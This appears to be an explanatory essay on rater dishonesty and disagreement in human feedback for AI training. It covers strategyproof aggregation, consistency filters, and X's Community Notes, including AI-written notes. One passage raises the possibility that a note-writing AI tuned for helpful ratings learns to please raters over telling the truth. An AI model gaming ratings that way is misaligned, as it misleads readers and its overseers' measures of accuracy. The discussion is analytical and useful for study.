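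Suppose 100 raters judge whether a legal answer contains a mistake. Thirty say yes, but on average the raters predicted that only 15% would. Those who said yes score log(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69, and those who said no score log(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than people expected. The rule favors honesty because a rater who has found a mistake has reason to expect a higher share of yes answers than raters who missed it would predict.

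If everyone says no and predicts that everyone else will, the ratio is 1 and the main score is zero. Honest raters average 0.07 in the example, so raters no longer score higher by all saying no. But they may still settle on that if the extra reward for honesty is too small to justify the effort of reading.

Both methods suit paid annotators better than users, who are unpaid and rarely judge the same answer as anyone else. The truth serum also needs a large group for each question and takes up more of every rater's time. Neither method can do much about someone with a larger stake in the outcome. Lying about the answer she dislikes costs Ana 9 cents, which wouldn't deter a gambler who has bet thousands of dollars on a leaderboard.

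### Rules that don't reward exaggeration

A provider can also reduce the effect of dishonest ratings by combining them differently, for example by taking the median instead of the mean. Suppose three people's honest scores for an answer are 4, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 6. If the first person reports 0 instead of 4 to pull the result down, the mean falls to 4.7, but the median stays at 6.

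Under the median, the person who wants a 4 can't gain by lying. Any rating up to 6 leaves the result at 6, and a higher one moves it further from 4. The person who gave an 8 can't gain either, because lying can only leave the result at 6 or lower it. The person who gave a 6 already has the result they wanted. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting.

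The median doesn't protect a result when most of the ratings are careless or dishonest. If two of the three people report 0, the median is 0. The median can also hide an honest rating that is far from the others. If two people give a medical answer 8 and the third gives it 0 after noticing a dangerous dose, the median is 8.

Training a model involves many features at once, which makes the problem harder. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied annotators who want the finished model to suit their own preferences. They proved that under two existing methods for combining diverse preferences, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting theirs. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator could, in the worst case, make the model almost worthless to the group. In their example, the annotator exaggerated a preference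 about a feature nobody cared about.

Removing every incentive to rate dishonestly can also make the resulting model much worse. The researchers proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, the worst case is a tenth of the achievable benefit. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator could leave the other nine with a model they dislike, and the two fixed options might both be bad.

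These are worst cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a median does better if the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently. Their method uses each annotator's choices to estimate how much weight that annotator gives each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the model that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data. Suppose three annotators' weights for warmth are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the first annotator's choices imply a weight of −5 instead, the mean falls from 0.43 to −1.3, while the median stays at 0.5.

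The assumption is hard to meet, because making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer. The method is also only approximately strategyproof, so an annotator may still gain by lying. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. A company could collect that much data from paid annotators, but not from users who rate an answer once or twice a year.

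Kleine Buening and colleagues chose this approach partly because they consider payments impractical in many real applications. Others have designed payments for RLHF, often based on an auction rule that charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. Hao and Duan's system instead encourages honest reports by identifying the most accurate annotator over time and adjusting how much influence each annotator has. That could work for annotators who care about their future influence, but not for someone who needs to change only one result.

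## Does discarding unreliable raters also discard honest disagreement?

It does if the provider identifies unreliable raters by how often they disagree with other raters. That method flags careful people with unusual tastes along with people who click at random.

### Four reasons two raters disagree

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to a landlord who won't return a deposit. Answer A is a short, firm letter that threatens to go to court. Answer B is a longer, friendly letter that explains the law and proposes a compromise. The provider asks which answer is more helpful. Two raters could choose differently for at least four reasons:

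- *Carelessness*: One rater read both letters and chose B, while the other clicked on A because it was on the left. The provider should discard the careless rating or give it less weight.
- *Different readings of the question*: One rater takes "helpful" to mean ready to send and picks A. The other takes it to mean informative and picks B. Clearer instructions, or two separate questions, would help.
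- *No settled view*: Both raters find the letters about equally good and pick one because they have to. Either might choose differently next week, so the provider should let them call a tie.
- *Different values*: One rater thinks tenants should insist on their rights, and the other thinks it matters more to stay on good terms. Clearer instructions wouldn't change either choice, and the provider should keep both.

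*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two training datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs of answers in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and most often attributed the disagreement to the answers' length (38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2). An ambiguous request played a part in 20% and 22% of cases, respectively. For example, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other displayed its command prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

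Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. They could see when answers differed in length but not when an annotator had been inattentive, so they may have attributed some careless ratings to taste. Still, HelpSteer2 had left pairs with high disagreement out of its published data, which probably removed many honest differences along with the mistakes.

### Why agreement can't tell them apart

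Even careful raters may hardly agree. The four students in the study by Zhao and colleagues had unlimited time, were interested in the subject and could ask for clarification. They judged answers from four pairs of models on five aspects: thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged only about 0.06 for the four students across the 20 combinations of models and aspects. The average was 0.10 when GPT-3.5 was compared with the much stronger GPT-4o, and 0.01 when Llama-3-70B was compared with GPT-4o. Kappa can also be low because most verdicts are the same, and four students are a small sample. But a provider that saw only these figures could easily conclude that the students had clicked at random.

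Judging raters by agreement can even make a careful rater look as bad as a careless one. Suppose 80% of careful raters like short answers and 20% like long ones. On 100 pairs of answers that differ only in length, a careful rater who likes long answers never matches the majority. On another 100 pairs, one answer is plainly better and all careful raters choose it. The rater who likes long answers therefore matches the majority on half of the 200 pairs, about as often as someone who clicks at random. On the first 100 pairs alone, the random clicker matches it more often. The Dawid-Skene method, which uses agreement to estimate accuracy, could estimate that the careful rater is usually wrong on those pairs and count each of that rater's votes for a long answer as evidence for the short one.

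Other checks separate some of the causes:

| Reason for disagreement | Same choice when asked again? | Passes easy gold questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | Often not |
| Different reading of the question | Usually | Usually |
| No settled view | Often not | Usually |
| Different values | Usually | Usually |

These checks can't show whether raters disagree because they understood the rating question differently or because they have different values. To find out, the provider has to ask raters for their reasons, or clarify the question and see whether they disagree less. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, so at least some of their disagreement came from a question that combined the two.

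For comparison sites, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether each visitor's overall ranking of models resembles other people's. Raters who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which systems are better. This check requires many votes per visitor. They also argue that split votes on open-ended questions are useful because they may show that two models are about equally good.

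### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should check whether a rating reflects any preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes".

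The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the moment. Such a preference can change with the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two letters is easier than answering an abstract question about policy. They expect the problem to be worst for value judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

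The researchers tested this on two datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. These all involved greetings, thanks or factual questions, on which they thought nobody would have a real preference. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed four more cases to inattention or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view.

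These shares describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could care about. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The paper gives two figures for how often scores for similar prompts and answers differ by at least 15 points, 20% in one table and 55% in another, although both tables use the same similarity cutoff.

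The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer from an AI model would be. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Most judgments were fairly stable, with each person's two scores falling within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but 17% of the time they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

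### Did the consistency filter remove noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average scores by about 13 points. But for this test they didn't measure inconsistency by comparing a person's repeated ratings of the same prompt. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or criminal activity, and calculated for each rater

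inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores then vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

However, Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose a rater gives five prompts about crime scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on what each one asks for. The variance is 800, and if the rater's scores vary as much in random groups, the ratio of the two variances is 1. Another rater gives the same prompts 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90, a variance of 14. If that rater's random groups also have a variance of 800, the ratio is about 0.02. The second rater looks far more consistent but may just be reacting to the word "crime".

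Raters who react to the topic would also score borderline prompts as more harmful. That could explain why the raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores.

The two headline figures also overstate the effect of the filter. The 13-point difference is between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

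The 18.6% figure apparently adds together two results from a simulation with panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority verdict than panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts, or 7%. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Most of the prompts were borderline by design, and verdicts on borderline prompts flip easily.

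Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the less consistent raters gave lower scores on average, so their scores weren't random errors around a shared opinion. But honest disagreement would produce the same pattern if those raters considered fewer prompts harmful.

Other evidence suggests that many of the removed ratings carried information. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed an attention check. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. Their scores were also partly predictable. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's scores on 50 prompts were off by an average of 19.6 points when it was given that person's scores on the other 100, and by 25.4 points when it was given the group's average scores instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how high each person tends to score. The figures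 also combine all the raters, so the least consistent ones could still have been guessing much of the time.

A better test would be to ask the same people to score the same prompts again. If the more lenient raters gave similar scores both times, a provider would have no reason to treat their leniency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items in ordinary annotation work, which they estimate would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures would produce a better reward model.

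### How Community Notes uses disagreement

The social network X uses disagreement among raters as evidence. In its Community Notes program, contributors write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X says a note appears publicly only if enough people "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

X estimates these points of view from people's past ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula:

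predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's generosity, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The algorithm fits all five terms to the ratings at the same time, and a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

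Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 90 raters from the first camp call a note helpful and all 10 from the second call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings with an f_n of 0.5 and an i_n of 0.2, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If 80% of each camp call another note helpful, its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.5, so it appears despite its lower overall approval.

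The real algorithm also penalizes large values, and penalizes i_n more heavily than the viewpoint terms. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) explains that the algorithm therefore tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint, and that an additional favorable rating from a like-minded person can lower a note's score. The penalty also has the same effect as starting each note with about nine "not helpful" ratings.

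According to a 2024 version of Community Notes' *contributor scores*, the algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and the second counts only people who have made at least ten ratings and have a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. The program gives more weight to those who are good at recognizing which notes people with different viewpoints will find helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) adds that raters may be penalized for approving a note that ends up classed as unhelpful.

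Community Notes filters its raters too, but it compares them with a consensus across camps instead of a simple majority. Someone from a small camp can keep their influence by recognizing notes that both camps accept, but someone who is repeatedly right when both camps are wrong may lose it. The scale of viewpoints also has only one dimension, so it can't represent every kind of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says X chose a single dimension to avoid overfitting.

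### Accuracy, silence and notes written by AI

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on one contested subject. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. This doesn't show how many accurate notes stayed hidden. *Community Notes* (2025) cites the criticism that X publishes few of the notes people write, and argues that the algorithm doesn't correct bias by omission. If one camp rejects an accurate note, readers may never see it. Requiring support from both camps also can't correct a mistake that both make.

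AI systems have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program, describe the largest of these systems, which their company runs. In June 2026, this system wrote 52% of the notes that earned helpful status and used only 22% of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

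The team tuned this system to get as many notes as possible rated helpful, partly by training one of its models on Community Notes data. As with any training for ratings, the system could learn what both camps like to read instead of what is true. Flattering one side should be less effective, because the system would have to persuade people who usually disagree with each other. But the success figures come from the same ratings, so they don't measure whether the notes are accurate.

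### Choosing a remedy for the task

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends treating disagreement differently depending on how subjective the task is. Removing raters is easiest to defend when a question has a clear answer and the evidence against them doesn't depend on what other raters think. A provider can reasonably remove someone who repeatedly prefers programs that crash, or who fails easy gold questions, but it shouldn't remove someone for disagreeing about whether a joke is funny or a prompt is harmful.

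Weighting raters by skill makes sense when a question has one correct answer, such as whether a legal answer misstates the law. The weights should be based on how accurately each rater judges answers that the provider has checked. On questions of taste, weighting raters by how often they agree with others would give even more influence to a majority that already wins every vote.

A provider can also estimate a separate answer for each group of raters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed NUTMEG, a method that does this while discounting careless ratings. They tested it on simulated data in which 80% of raters belonged to one group and 20% to another. As the groups disagreed more often, Dawid-Skene and similar methods still recovered the majority's views but lost the minority's, while NUTMEG recovered both fairly well. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the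 true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes each item has one right answer.

The simulation favored NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared the same view, as the method assumes. NUTMEG was also less accurate for the minority group. Each item had five ratings and the minority made up 20% of raters, so if raters were assigned at random, about a third of items (0.8⁵) would have had no ratings from that group.

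A provider also has to choose how to group raters. In the PluriHarms data, demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, so grouping raters by age or politics would miss most of their differences. Grouping them by their past ratings may work better.

Separate answers for each group of raters are useful for length, tone or local customs if the product can adapt to each user. They are hard to defend for facts, because if one group believes a false medical claim, the method would record it as that group's correct answer.

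A provider that needs one rule for everyone should report the split when raters' values differ. If 55 of 100 raters consider a request harmful, labeling it "harmful" leaves out the 45 who don't. Reward models can also obscure disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's choice. Their own reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, was better at recognizing disputed pairs.

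A provider that knows its raters are split still has to decide for itself what the assistant should do. X can leave a note hidden when the two camps disagree, but an assistant has to either answer the request or refuse it. The provider shouldn't present its decision as something the raters agreed on.
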